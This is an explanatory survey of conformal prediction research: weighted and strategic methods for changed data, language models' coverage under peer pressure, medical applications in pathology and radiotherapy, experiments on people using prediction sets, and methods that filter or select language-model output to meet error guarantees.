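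Prinster and colleagues start from the unordered collection of calibration cases plus the new one, and weight each case by the probability that it arrived last. If the cases are exchangeable, these probabilities are equal and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. They prove that the right weights give at least 1−α coverage for any joint distribution that has a density, however strongly the cases depend on one another. In general, though, calculating the weights requires knowing that distribution and going through every possible order of the cases, and twenty cases have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Someone who knew the distribution could also compute a good prediction set without conformal prediction.

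The theorem becomes useful when most of the unknown terms cancel. If a protein's properties don't depend on why the laboratory picked it, the weights depend only on the selection rule. The laboratory wrote that rule, so it can compute the weights instead of estimating them. Prinster and colleagues report that their practical versions maintained coverage, and leading alternatives did not, in simulated protein design and in active learning, where a model picks the examples it will learn from. The result doesn't cover Recht's hospital, because moving a patient to intensive care changes the patient's outcome, not just which patients the model sees.

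People can also change their inputs to influence a prediction. A loan applicant might move debts between accounts to look safer without becoming any more likely to repay. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) ask the user to list the alterations people might make, including no alteration. For each calibration case, the method computes the score under every alteration and keeps the highest. If an applicant's score is 0.3 with honest inputs and 0.5 and 0.8 under two alterations, the method uses 0.8. The ordinary split procedure then gives at least 1−α coverage for all the listed alterations at once. Honest applicants get larger sets than they need, because the threshold allows for the worst alteration on the list.

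This guarantee assumes that the alterations leave the outcome unchanged and that the list is roughly right. If people do something not on the list, coverage falls by at most the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between their real behaviour and the closest listed behaviour. This distance can be large even when the behaviours barely differ. If the lender expects every applicant to hide exactly $1,000 of debt and they all hide $1,001, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, although coverage might barely fall. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend including some randomness in the listed behaviours.

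### Language models under peer pressure

Exchangeability can fail when language models read one another's answers, even if the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same kinds of questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 73.9%, against a target of 90%. The conversation removed the correct answer from the prediction set in about 20% of cases and added it in about 3%. When the other models disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%.

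Pressure affected some models much more than others. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B, although the two had been almost equally confident when answering alone. Average coverage also understated the drop on some questions. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, whose overall coverage fell to about 76% under pressure, but coverage fell from 87% to 47% among questions on which it had been just confident enough to include the correct answer.

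Weighting by the questions can't repair this, because the same questions appear in calibration and in use, so every ratio is 1. Including the conversation in the weighting would require a fixed new distribution to compare with the old one, and there is none when someone can change the conversation at will. Recalibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90.0%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Recalibration also requires the operator to anticipate the pressure and collect labelled examples of it.

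Hu and Su wrote the conversations themselves, so their experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens among models that are working together. A more ordinary problem is that a language model's run-time settings may change after calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) analyses which guarantees still hold when they do.

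### Knowledge of the shift or prompt feedback

Prinster and colleagues distinguish weighted methods, which use knowledge of a shift to adjust before the next prediction, from adaptive methods, which respond to errors afterwards and whose guarantees are most meaningful over the long run. Like the weighted methods, strategic conformal prediction needs advance knowledge, in this case the list of alterations. Conformal decision theory needs feedback on losses and a safe setting to fall back on.

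An electricity company that forecasts demand an hour ahead learns its error within the hour, so the adaptive update suits it even if nobody understands why demand has changed. A lender may wait years to find out who defaults, and would issue thousands of loans before the first correction. But it can see at once that its applicants are younger or have more debt than before, and can reweight its old cases to match. If a recession then makes the same kinds of applicants more likely to default, the weights will be wrong, and the lender won't know until the defaults arrive.

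The operator of a language model under peer pressure may have neither kind of information. The pressure can vary in ways nobody can specify in advance, and in many uses nobody checks the answers soon enough to supply feedback. Hu and Su suggest calibrating on a range of invented conversations, or detecting the change as it happens, but they haven't tested either.

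## Whether prediction sets improve decisions: evidence from medicine

A doctor who is unsure what is wrong with a patient draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and then looks for evidence to shorten it. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman gives the similarity between prediction sets and these lists as one reason medical researchers took an interest in conformal prediction. Another is the method's possible use in triage, where the first task is often to rule a dangerous condition in or out. If the prediction set for a mole contains both melanoma and a harmless condition, the doctor can send the patient to a specialist.

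Prediction sets might therefore improve care by sorting the cases a computer can handle from those that need a person, or by helping the person decide. Researchers can test the sorting on stored cases with known answers, but they have to run experiments with people to find out whether the sets help with decisions.

### Flagging doubtful biopsies

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) tested the sorting on prostate biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm. The researchers trained neural networks on 6,951 biopsies to recognise cancer, then used another 837 to set one threshold for the label "benign" and another for "cancer", with a target error rate of 0.1%.

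On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system alone made 14 errors, ten of them missed cancers. With conformal prediction it made one error, also a missed cancer. It returned both labels for 175 biopsies (22%) and flagged them for a pathologist. Flagging 22% at random would have left about 11 errors instead of one.

With two labels and a score based on the predicted probability, the procedure reduces to two cut-offs on the system's estimated probability of cancer. Biopsies that fall between them go to a pathologist.

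Olsson and colleagues' calibration set was too small for the stated error rate. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 calibration cases for each label, and they had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. Under the usual formula, every biopsy would have received both labels. Their paper instead defines the p-value as the share of calibration cases with more extreme scores, without counting the new case, so the p-value can be zero and the system can rule out a label. If their software follows that definition, the theorem limits the error rate to one in 472 for benign biopsies and one in 367 for cancers, or about 0.2% and 0.3%. These rates are still low, and the test set of 794 biopsies was too small to distinguish them from 0.1%, because about two errors would be expected at the higher rates and just under one at 0.1%.

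The study also tested the system on 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including rare cancers and harmless conditions that look like cancer. Without conformal prediction, the system was wrong about 44 of them (25%). With conformal prediction, it made three errors and flagged 143 biopsies (80%) for a pathologist to review. Of the 108 benign biopsies in this group, it flagged 106 and called the other two cancer, so it gave none of them a correct single label.

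Grading a cancer is more subjective than detecting it, so a set with several labels may fairly describe what experts know. Olsson and colleagues compared the system's grades with those 23 specialists had given to 87 biopsies. The prediction sets covered 65% of the specialists' individual votes at a 67% target, and 83% at an 80% target. Sets with more than one grade typically contained two.

The error rates exceeded their targets on slides from a different scanner and on slides from two other hospitals. A statistical test could detect the change with 10 to 49 slides, depending on the source. A hospital could run such a test before adopting the system, but the conformal procedure doesn't include it.

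### A lung-cancer classifier that can abstain

Treatment for lung cancer depends on its type. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that tells two common types apart on digitised slides. When a prediction set contains both types, TRUECAM abstains and leaves the case to a pathologist. With a target error rate of 5%, it abstained on about 15 patients and reduced wrong diagnoses from the original model's 14 to fewer than four. The original model was wrong about 16% of the time, so its 14 errors imply about 90 test patients, and TRUECAM deferred roughly one in six of them.

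Conformal prediction was only partly responsible for this result. Zhang and colleagues call TRUECAM a wrapper, but they also changed the network so that it could estimate its own uncertainty, discarded the two-thirds of training image tiles that were least useful for identifying the type of cancer, and retrained the model on the rest. They report a cleaner comparison using the changed network before they discarded any tiles. Without conformal prediction, it misdiagnosed about one patient in eight. With conformal prediction and a target error rate of 1%, it gave a wrong definite answer for about one patient in 100, and 1.9% of its definite answers were wrong. These figures imply that it gave a definite answer for only about half of the patients.

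The team then mixed in an equal number of patients with cancers of other organs, as might happen if a laboratory sent the wrong slides. Coverage at a 95% target fell to 47.8%, almost exactly as expected, because neither label is right for a cancer of another organ and so only half of the cases could be covered. A filter for foreign slides helped, but a setting strict enough to catch 99% of them also rejected 39% of the genuine lung cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a looser filter and added conformal risk control to allow for the foreign slides it missed. In simulations, this kept coverage near 95% over a wide range of mixtures, and the system abstained more often as the share of foreign slides grew.

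### Intervals for radiation dose

Radiotherapy planners decide how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and neural networks can now predict a plan from a scan. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault added intervals to such predictions for patients with head and neck cancer in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (2026). They randomly split 100 patients whom the model had not seen into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and did this 25 times.

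The model predicts a dose for each voxel, a small cube of the body. The voxels of one patient aren't exchangeable with those of another, so Brodeur and colleagues gave each patient a single score. One version uses the patient's largest voxel error, which gives a 90% chance that the intervals contain the true dose in every voxel of a new patient. The other uses the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors, which gives a 90% chance that the intervals contain the true dose in at least 90% of a new patient's voxels.

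Both versions achieved average coverage of between 89% and 91%, but the intervals were wide. With one threshold for the whole body, the first version's intervals were typically 44 to 56 gray (the unit of radiation dose) wide, when the main tumour target receives 70 gray. Scaling the intervals by the model's own uncertainty widened them further, and in the organs that doctors try to spare, the typical interval ran from 0 to 80 gray, the full range the researchers allowed. The second version's intervals were typically 8 to 19 gray wide, while the model's average error was 2.5 gray.

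The intervals are wide partly because, in the first version, one badly predicted voxel widens all of them. They are also wide because a patient can have several acceptable plans, such as one that spares the left salivary gland at the expense of the right and another that does the reverse. An interval for each voxel has to allow high and low doses in both glands, so the prediction set also includes a plan that damages both. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the width may limit clinical use, and recommend that future work target clinically meaningful features of a plan. They suggest using the intervals to pick out cases for review, but did not measure how many cases that would be or whether a review would improve the plans.

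All three teams worked with stored slides or treatment plans. Olsson and colleagues list the lack of prospective validation as a limitation. They also calculated how well the system and a pathologist would do together, but assumed the pathologist would judge the flagged biopsies with expert accuracy. A prospective trial would apply the sets to new patients as they arrive and compare doctors who see the sets with doctors who don't.

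### Experiments on people

Two preregistered experiments gave people prediction sets, though the participants were members of the public and the tasks weren't medical. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 450 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks. Some named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, others identified the emotion in an online comment, and the rest said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists, and told participants the coverage.

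The last two columns of the table give the difference in average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Model's best guess correct | Average size of conformal set | Conformal sets against no help | Conformal sets against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 labels | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 labels | 1.0 | 0.4 |
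| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 labels | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. For emotions, the effect of 0.4 corresponds to 59.1% correct answers with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. People answered significantly faster with them only in the task about names.

Cresswell and colleagues departed from their registered plan by replacing one dataset, which turned out to contain many non-English sentences, and using a simpler statistical test. Neither change looks like an attempt to rescue a weak result, and the effect appeared in all three tasks.

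The experiment can't fully separate two possible causes of the effect. Conformal sets vary in length, which shows people how sure the model is, but they were also shorter on average than the three-label lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. When the researchers made the sets for emotions slightly longer, at 2.77 labels on average, fewer sets contained a single label and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

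The three-label lists were also a weaker comparison than they could have been, because participants saw neither the model's ranking nor its probabilities and so couldn't tell which label was its best guess. For emotions and names, that best guess was right more often than people were, even when they had a conformal set. Someone who accepted it for every comment would have got 67% right. For objects, people beat the model even without help. The results for emotions and names give some support to Recht's preference for single predictions, although he had in mind decisions that people can later correct.

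*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), from Hullman's group, compared conformal sets with a stronger alternative. In it, 600 people each labeled 16 images. They saw no prediction, the model's top prediction with its softmax score, its top ten predictions with their scores, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Four of the 16 images resembled the model's training data. The researchers degraded the other 12 with severe blur or with artificial snow or frost, choosing the kinds of damage that most reduced the model's accuracy.

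People were less accurate with conformal sets than with the model's top guesses and their scores on the ordinary images, but the conformal sets gave some advantage on the spoiled images, especially when the sets were short. A plausible explanation is that the scores on ordinary images were well calibrated, so they gave people more information than a bare list. On the spoiled images the scores became misleading, whereas the conformal sets grew longer and still usually contained the right answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will, because the spoiled images weren't exchangeable with the calibration images. The guarantee also requires the right answer to be among the possible labels, which it wasn't for the bladder cancers in the lung study.

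Long sets were a burden in this task. More than half of the ordinary images available to the researchers had sets with at most one label, but almost 5% had sets with more than 60. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to keep their display, the answers were about the same for all display types, and if anything participants undervalued the conformal sets.

The two experiments can be reconciled despite their titles. People did better with conformal sets than with an unranked list of fixed length, but the sets were no improvement when people could see a ranking and reliable scores. A hospital's choice would therefore depend on how reliable the model's scores are for its own patients. Designers can also change how people use the sets. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which some participants had to choose an answer from the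 prediction set, while others could choose any of 16 labels. The results suggest that the restriction makes people more accurate if the model is well calibrated. Few doctors would accept such a rule, because it would forbid any diagnosis that the model had missed.

### How medical papers misread the guarantee

Hullman's post on medical decisions lists four misreadings of conformal prediction. The most common is that it measures the uncertainty of each patient's diagnosis. She cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends the method as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The impossibility theorems rule out a useful guarantee for an individual patient without assumptions about the data.

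A model can be confidently wrong about a case unlike any it has seen, and its wrong answer then gets a low nonconformity score. Some papers nevertheless treat the score as a measure of how unusual a patient is, as if it could detect a change in the hospital's patients. Olsson and colleagues come close to this mistake when they write that an empty set typically means a case very different from the training data. None of their 179 unusual biopsies produced an empty set. The system flagged most of them because it couldn't choose between the two labels, which is useful but is not the same as detecting unfamiliar tissue.

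Other papers acknowledge that the guarantee fails when conditions change, but then cite newer methods as if these needed no further assumptions. Hullman points out that even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which she thinks assumes the least, requires the user to choose the class of changes to guard against. Her last example is that sceptics judge every version of conformal prediction by the limits of the simplest, a mistake she also finds in Recht's criticism.

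A reader who works with American health-insurance claims replied that coverage had held up in his data for long periods, even through Covid. He also described a problem that remains even when everyone understands the guarantee. A clinic might catch nearly every case of a disease by ordering a biopsy whenever the predicted risk exceeds 1%, but an individual patient can't tell from that high detection rate whether the biopsy is worth having.

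### Sets built around the cost of mistakes

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, extend this objection, arguing that coverage is only loosely connected to what a decision-maker needs. Suppose a patient has either eczema or melanoma, and a biopsy does 10 units of harm whatever it finds. Sending the patient home with a cream does no harm if the condition is eczema and 1,000 units if it is melanoma. The biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 1%. A doctor with a calibrated probability can compare it with that threshold and decide. A prediction set containing both conditions doesn't tell the doctor whether to do the biopsy, because the set would be the same whether the chance of melanoma was 60% or 0.5%.

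Hullman and colleagues also question accuracy as a measure of good decisions, which affects how much doctors can learn from the experiments above. A doctor who treats a suspicious mole as melanoma has still made a reasonable decision if it turns out to be psoriasis, provided that melanoma was more likely given the available evidence. Sometimes the doctor should act on the less likely diagnosis because missing it would be much worse, but an experiment that counts correct labels treats all errors alike.

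Researchers have recently tried two ways of connecting the sets with the losses from each decision. Kiyani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the decision-maker should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. If the set for a patient is {eczema, psoriasis}, the largest possible loss is 2 with the cream and 10 with the biopsy, so the doctor prescribes the cream. This is the best rule for someone who wants to limit the loss in 95% of cases and doesn't mind what happens in the other 5%.

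Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that the other 5% may contain the disasters. They look for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst situation that the coverage allows. For a given action, let "in" be the largest loss over the outcomes in the set and "out" the largest loss over the outcomes it leaves out. The worst expected loss is then

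in + α × (out − in) if out is larger than in, and otherwise just in.

The least favourable distribution puts probability α, the most it can, on the worst outcome outside the set, and the rest on the worst outcome inside. With α = 0.05, the cream's worst expected loss is 2 + 0.05 × 998 = 51.9, against 10 for the biopsy, so under this rule the biopsy is the better choice even though melanoma isn't in the set. The cream becomes the better choice only when α falls below about 0.8%, so with losses like these, a doctor needs coverage above about 99.2% to rule out melanoma using prediction sets.

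In the second half of their paper, Wang and Dobriban choose sets that lead to good actions, whereas the usual methods try to make sets short. Suppose a patient's probabilities are 70% for eczema, 27% for psoriasis and 3% for melanoma, and the required coverage is 95%. For each action, the method finds the smallest value that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. It weights that value by 0.95 and the action's worst possible loss by 0.05. The cream scores 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51.9 and the biopsy scores 10, so the method picks the biopsy. It then returns every diagnosis for which the biopsy's loss is at most 10, which is all three.

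The set contains three labels because the biopsy is acceptable for all three. A doctor would be wrong to read the set as a differential diagnosis and take its length as a sign of great uncertainty. The full method also varies the level of coverage between patients, and a final calibration step keeps the average at the target.

Wang and Dobriban report that, in tests that included medical diagnosis, their method led to fewer critical mistakes than Kiyani and colleagues' approach or choosing the best action according to the model's probabilities. The gains were largest when outcomes outside the set were especially harmful. This answers part of the objection, since the user now has a set designed for the decision and a rule for acting on it.

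However, the proof that the rule is optimal assumes the stated coverage for every individual patient, which no distribution-free method can usefully provide. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the rule still works with average coverage. Someone must also score the harm of a missed melanoma and of an unnecessary biopsy on the same scale before seeing the patient, and patients may disagree about the scores.

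Hullman and colleagues also point out that doctors have information the model lacks, a difficulty the new rule doesn't resolve. The rule selects an action using only the prediction set, the error rate and the table of losses. If the patient mentions that the mole has doubled in size since the spring, the doctor has to decide without the rule's help how much that should change the answer.

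## Whether free-form language-model output can carry a guarantee

Split conformal prediction scores every possible answer and returns those that pass the threshold. This is easy for a classifier with 1,000 labels, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers. No computer can score them all, and nobody could read a prediction set containing even a tiny fraction of them.

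Calibration also requires someone to decide which answers are right. A photograph of a fox squirrel has one correct label, but there are many acceptable biographies of Abraham Lincoln, and a biography may contain nine true statements and one false one. Researchers have to choose a standard of correctness and apply it to every calibration case, and the guarantee then refers to that standard. If a computer program labels the answers, the guarantee concerns the program's labels, which may differ from an expert's.

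### Sampling until one answer is probably acceptable

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, avoided listing every answer by drawing samples from the model. For each prompt, their method builds a set of answers as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score (for instance, the probability the model gives it) is too low, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
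3. Stop if the set as a whole scores high enough, or if the number of samples has reached a limit, which was 20 in the experiments. Otherwise return to step 1.

The method has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping, so the user can't calibrate it by sorting one list of scores. Quach and colleagues test many combinations of thresholds on the calibration prompts. For each combination, they test the hypothesis that the set lacks an acceptable answer more often than the user allows. Suppose the user allows 10% and has 100 calibration prompts. A combination with a true failure rate of 10% would fail on four or fewer prompts only about 2.4% of the time, and on five or fewer about 5.8% of the time. At a 5% significance level, a combination therefore passes if it fails on at most four prompts. Testing many combinations requires a correction, because some would pass by luck.

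The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, at least 90% of new prompts get a set of answers that includes at least one acceptable answer. This is stronger than the usual conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and in all three the average failure rate stayed at or below the target. LLaMA-13B answered the trivia questions. On that task, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop sampling produced sets that were, on average across the targets, less than half the size of those from a method that only counted samples.

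If each sample had an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, four samples would be enough to include an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time. With a 20% chance, it would take 11. But more samples won't help with a question the model never answers acceptably. Suppose that for 15% of prompts, the model produces no acceptable answer within the limit of 20 samples. Then no combination of thresholds can achieve a 10% failure rate. Calibration should find no valid combination, and the method then returns no answers for the whole task, even to questions the model could have answered.

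Even when calibration succeeds, the user receives several answers without knowing which one is acceptable. A doctor given five different reports on an X-ray, for example, still has to look at the X-ray. Quach and colleagues partly address this with a second calibration step, which selects sentences from the sampled answers and bounds the chance that any selected sentence is wrong.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

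*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that makes a single answer less specific until it is probably true, then returns it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born in any town in the state, so a vague answer covers many possible facts, much as a wide interval covers many values. In this sense every answer is a prediction set, and deleting claims from the answer makes the set larger.

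Their method uses GPT-4 to break its own answer into separate claims. To score the claims, it asks GPT-4 the same question five more times. A claim gains a point for each new answer that supports it and loses a point for each one that contradicts it. An invented answer about Lincoln might get these scores:

| Claim | Score | True |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th American president | 5 | Yes |
| He led the country during the Civil War | 4 | Yes |
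| He taught himself law | 1 | Yes |
| He was born in Idaho | 0 | No |

To set the threshold, someone checks every claim in a set of calibration answers and records the highest score of any false claim in each answer. With 50 calibration answers and a target error rate of 20%, the threshold is the 41st smallest of these scores, since 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41. If the threshold is 2, the method deletes every claim that scores 2 or less, which leaves "Lincoln was the 16th American president and led the country during the Civil War." This removes the error about Idaho, along with a true claim about Lincoln's legal training.

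If the questions are exchangeable, then by the usual argument from ranks, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer has at least an 80% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. When it does, the method deletes every false claim. GPT-4 then rewrites the remaining claims as prose, and the guarantee assumes that the rewriting adds and omits nothing.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80% when the method deleted roughly half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share by around 15 percentage points, from the high 70s. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps had a similar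 effect. Each random split had only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, and the measured share had a standard deviation of about nine points across splits.

An answer can satisfy this guarantee without answering the question, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so always counts as correct. One of the mathematics problems was to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 gave the middle term as i when it should be −i, and so got 3i instead of i. The filter deleted that step and kept the other two, leaving the user to finish the problem. It deleted the whole biography of one Colombian athlete, and the final reply recommended a search engine.

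### How much text is left at strict targets

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) measured this loss on health questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. When they targeted a 90% chance that no false claims would remain, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average. It removed nearly all of the answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

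Their first remedy is a better score, a weighted combination of four existing ones. They choose the weights to keep as many claims as possible. Changing a weight also changes the threshold that calibration will produce, so they worked out how to account for that effect. They choose the weights on separate data from the final calibration, so the guarantee still holds. The new score raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so more than half are still lost on average.

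The second remedy is to let the target vary. For each question, the method picks a probability low enough to keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers, and reports that probability to the user. The vaccine answer remained almost intact, with a reported probability of 63%. Across the health questions, most of the text remained, and the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%.

These reported probabilities have their own guarantee. Among answers with a reported probability between 70% and 80%, for example, the share with no false claims equals the average reported probability, apart from chance variation. The user can also require this to hold separately within chosen groups of questions. Even if the probability is accurate, a 63% chance that medical advice contains no errors may not reassure a patient much.

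The original filter's guarantee also holds only on average, so its error rate can differ between topics. Cherian and colleagues showed this with biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold, the filter had a higher error rate for people whose pages were viewed less often. The researchers replaced the single threshold with one that depends on the prompt, using the quantile regression that Gibbs and colleagues had developed for groups. The new filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, and its error rate stayed close to the target at every level of popularity.

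In their main biography experiments, Cherian and colleagues counted an answer as acceptable if it contained at most three false claims. They relaxed the standard because their scores were worse at detecting false claims in biographies than in health answers. With a stricter standard, they would have had to delete too much text or report very low probabilities.

The labels also warrant some caution because, for the health questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written some of the reference answers.

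### Selecting the outputs that are fit for use

A hospital with 500 machine-written X-ray reports might prefer to know which ones it can use as they are. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects some outputs from such a batch and leaves the rest for people to check. "Alignment" here means only that an output meets a standard the user chooses, such as agreement with a radiologist's report.

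The user starts with labelled outputs from the same model. One part of these trains a predictor, which estimates from features such as the similarity between repeated answers whether an output is good. The other part, with n outputs, is for calibration. The method gives each new output a p-value:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that the predictor scored at least as high) / (n + 1).

A low p-value therefore means few bad outputs looked as good as this one. To select from a batch of m outputs, the method uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and selects the outputs with the k smallest p-values.

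Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration reports, 20 of them bad, and wants at most 10% of the reports it selects from a batch of ten to be bad. The p-values of the new reports are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.21. The limits are 0.01 for the first, 0.02 for the second, and so on up to 0.10. The fourth p-value equals its limit of 0.04 and all the later ones exceed theirs, so the hospital uses the first four reports.

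The rule works because a new report has at most a 4% chance of both being bad and having a p-value of 0.04 or less. A batch of ten therefore contains, on average, at most 0.4 bad reports at or below the cut-off, which is 10% of the four selected. The full proof must also account for the cut-off's dependence on the data. The rule guarantees that the expected share of bad outputs among those selected is at most α, provided the new outputs are exchangeable with the calibration outputs.

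Unlike ordinary coverage, this guarantee concerns the outputs people will use, but it is still an average over batches. If one of the hospital's four reports is bad, the share of bad reports in that batch is 25%. If the method selects nothing, the share counts as zero, so the guarantee holds even when the method provides no usable reports.

Gui and colleagues tested the method in 500 runs of 500 trivia questions each. The average share of wrong answers among those selected stayed within the target. LLaMA-2-13B-chat got at most about 25% of the questions wrong, and with a 5% target the method could select up to half of its correct answers. OPT-13B, an older model, got about half of the questions wrong, and at the same target the method selected almost none of its answers.

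They also tried trusting the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, for example by accepting answers it rated at least 95% likely when the target was 5%. This approach accepted too many wrong answers and fewer correct ones than their method. The conformal version needed only a few hundred labelled examples to work well.

With chest X-ray reports, the share of bad ones again stayed within the target, but the method found a smaller proportion of the good ones than it had with trivia. Gui and colleagues suggest this was because the task was harder and the model had seen few training examples. About 500 labelled reports were enough here too.

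How useful the guarantee is for X-rays depends on what counts as a good report. Gui and colleagues used a program to extract 14 findings from the generated report and from the radiologist's, and counted the generated one as good if at least 12 matched. Quach and colleagues had used the same program on the same collection of X-rays but required all 14 to match, so a report with two wrong findings would be good only by Gui and colleagues' standard. Gui and colleagues note that the program's results can also differ from human readers' judgments, and suggest repeating the experiment with human labels.

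### A newer model, and questions it can't answer

The models in these experiments are now old, and a better model should leave less for a filter to delete. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) repeated the claim-deletion experiment on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, with Llama-3.3-70B as the writer, GPT-4o as the scorer and GPT-5.4 as the labeler. Claim deletion met its targets in both tasks, but in mathematics a very large share of its answers were incomplete once the target reached 60%. GPT-5.4 judged an answer complete only if it reached the right final result, and a solution rarely does after losing a step.

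Emmenegger and colleagues therefore choose among whole answers and leave their text unchanged. Their method samples 20 answers to each question. It scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct, then multiplies the scores within each answer. It keeps the answers whose product is above a threshold and returns one of them at random. An answer with a single doubtful claim gets a low product, so the method tends to return a different answer instead.

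For some questions, none of the 20 sampled answers is correct, so the method adds "I don't know" as an option that always passes the threshold. In the experiments, this option had a weight of 0.1 and each sampled answer had a weight of 0.045. If all 20 answers pass, the method returns "I don't know" 10% of the time. If only four pass, their total weight is 0.18, so the chance of "I don't know" is 0.1/0.28, or about 36%. If none pass, the method always returns "I don't know". It can therefore abstain on individual questions, whereas the method of Quach and colleagues abstains on the whole task when its calibration fails.

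The scores can be wrong. If all 20 answers are false but one looks convincing, the method may return it. Calibration limits how often this happens on average. A stricter threshold can make the result worse for a particular question if it removes a correct answer before a false one. Emmenegger and colleagues handle this with the worst-loss repair described earlier for conformal risk control. Their guarantee holds with a finite calibration set when the answer is chosen from 20 samples in this way. For sampling directly from the reweighted model, they prove it only in the limit of many samples per question.

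In mathematics, completeness fell less with the new method than with claim deletion as the target rose. Among the problems the new method answered, the share of complete solutions increased with the target. The biographies it returned also lost less completeness and helpfulness at strict targets than those shortened by claim deletion. But when GPT-5.4 also rated the abstentions, claim deletion scored higher on average for biographies, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily shortened biography above "I don't know". No people rated the answers, so we don't know whether users would agree.

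The biographies it returned were also slightly less likely to be free of false claims than those left after claim deletion. This is compatible with the guarantee because an abstention counts as factual. A system that abstains on half of all questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly meets a 90% target, even though 20% of the answers it gives are wrong.

### When no certificate is possible

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) allows the system to abstain but requires the average loss among the answers it releases to stay below a target. The preprint, by an independent researcher, covers tasks with a fixed format, such as finding names in a text, filling in the fields of a data record, answering short factual questions and choosing from several options. These are much easier to grade than essays or biographies, so the results don't depend on disputed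 labels.

The central impossibility result needs only a few lines of algebra. Let μ be the average loss if the system releases everything, M the largest possible loss, and p the share of answers it releases. The released answers contribute at most αp to the average loss, and the withheld ones at most M(1−p). Therefore μ ≤ αp + M(1−p), and if μ is above α, the share withheld must be at least

(μ − α) / (M − α).

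Suppose 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%. Even someone who could identify every wrong answer would have to withhold about 15.6% of the total, leaving 8.4 wrong answers out of 84.4. Kotte found an average loss of 0.24 when Qwen2.5-72B extracted names from news articles. A 3-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.42 on the same task, which raises the minimum share withheld to 35.6%. On a set of open factual questions, the average loss across five models was 0.80, which raises the minimum to 78%. More calibration data or a tighter statistical bound can't reduce these minimums.

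The limit applies to systems that either release an answer or withhold it. Claim deletion can make a bad answer acceptable, and the method of Emmenegger and colleagues can replace a bad answer with another sample, so both can do better than the limit.

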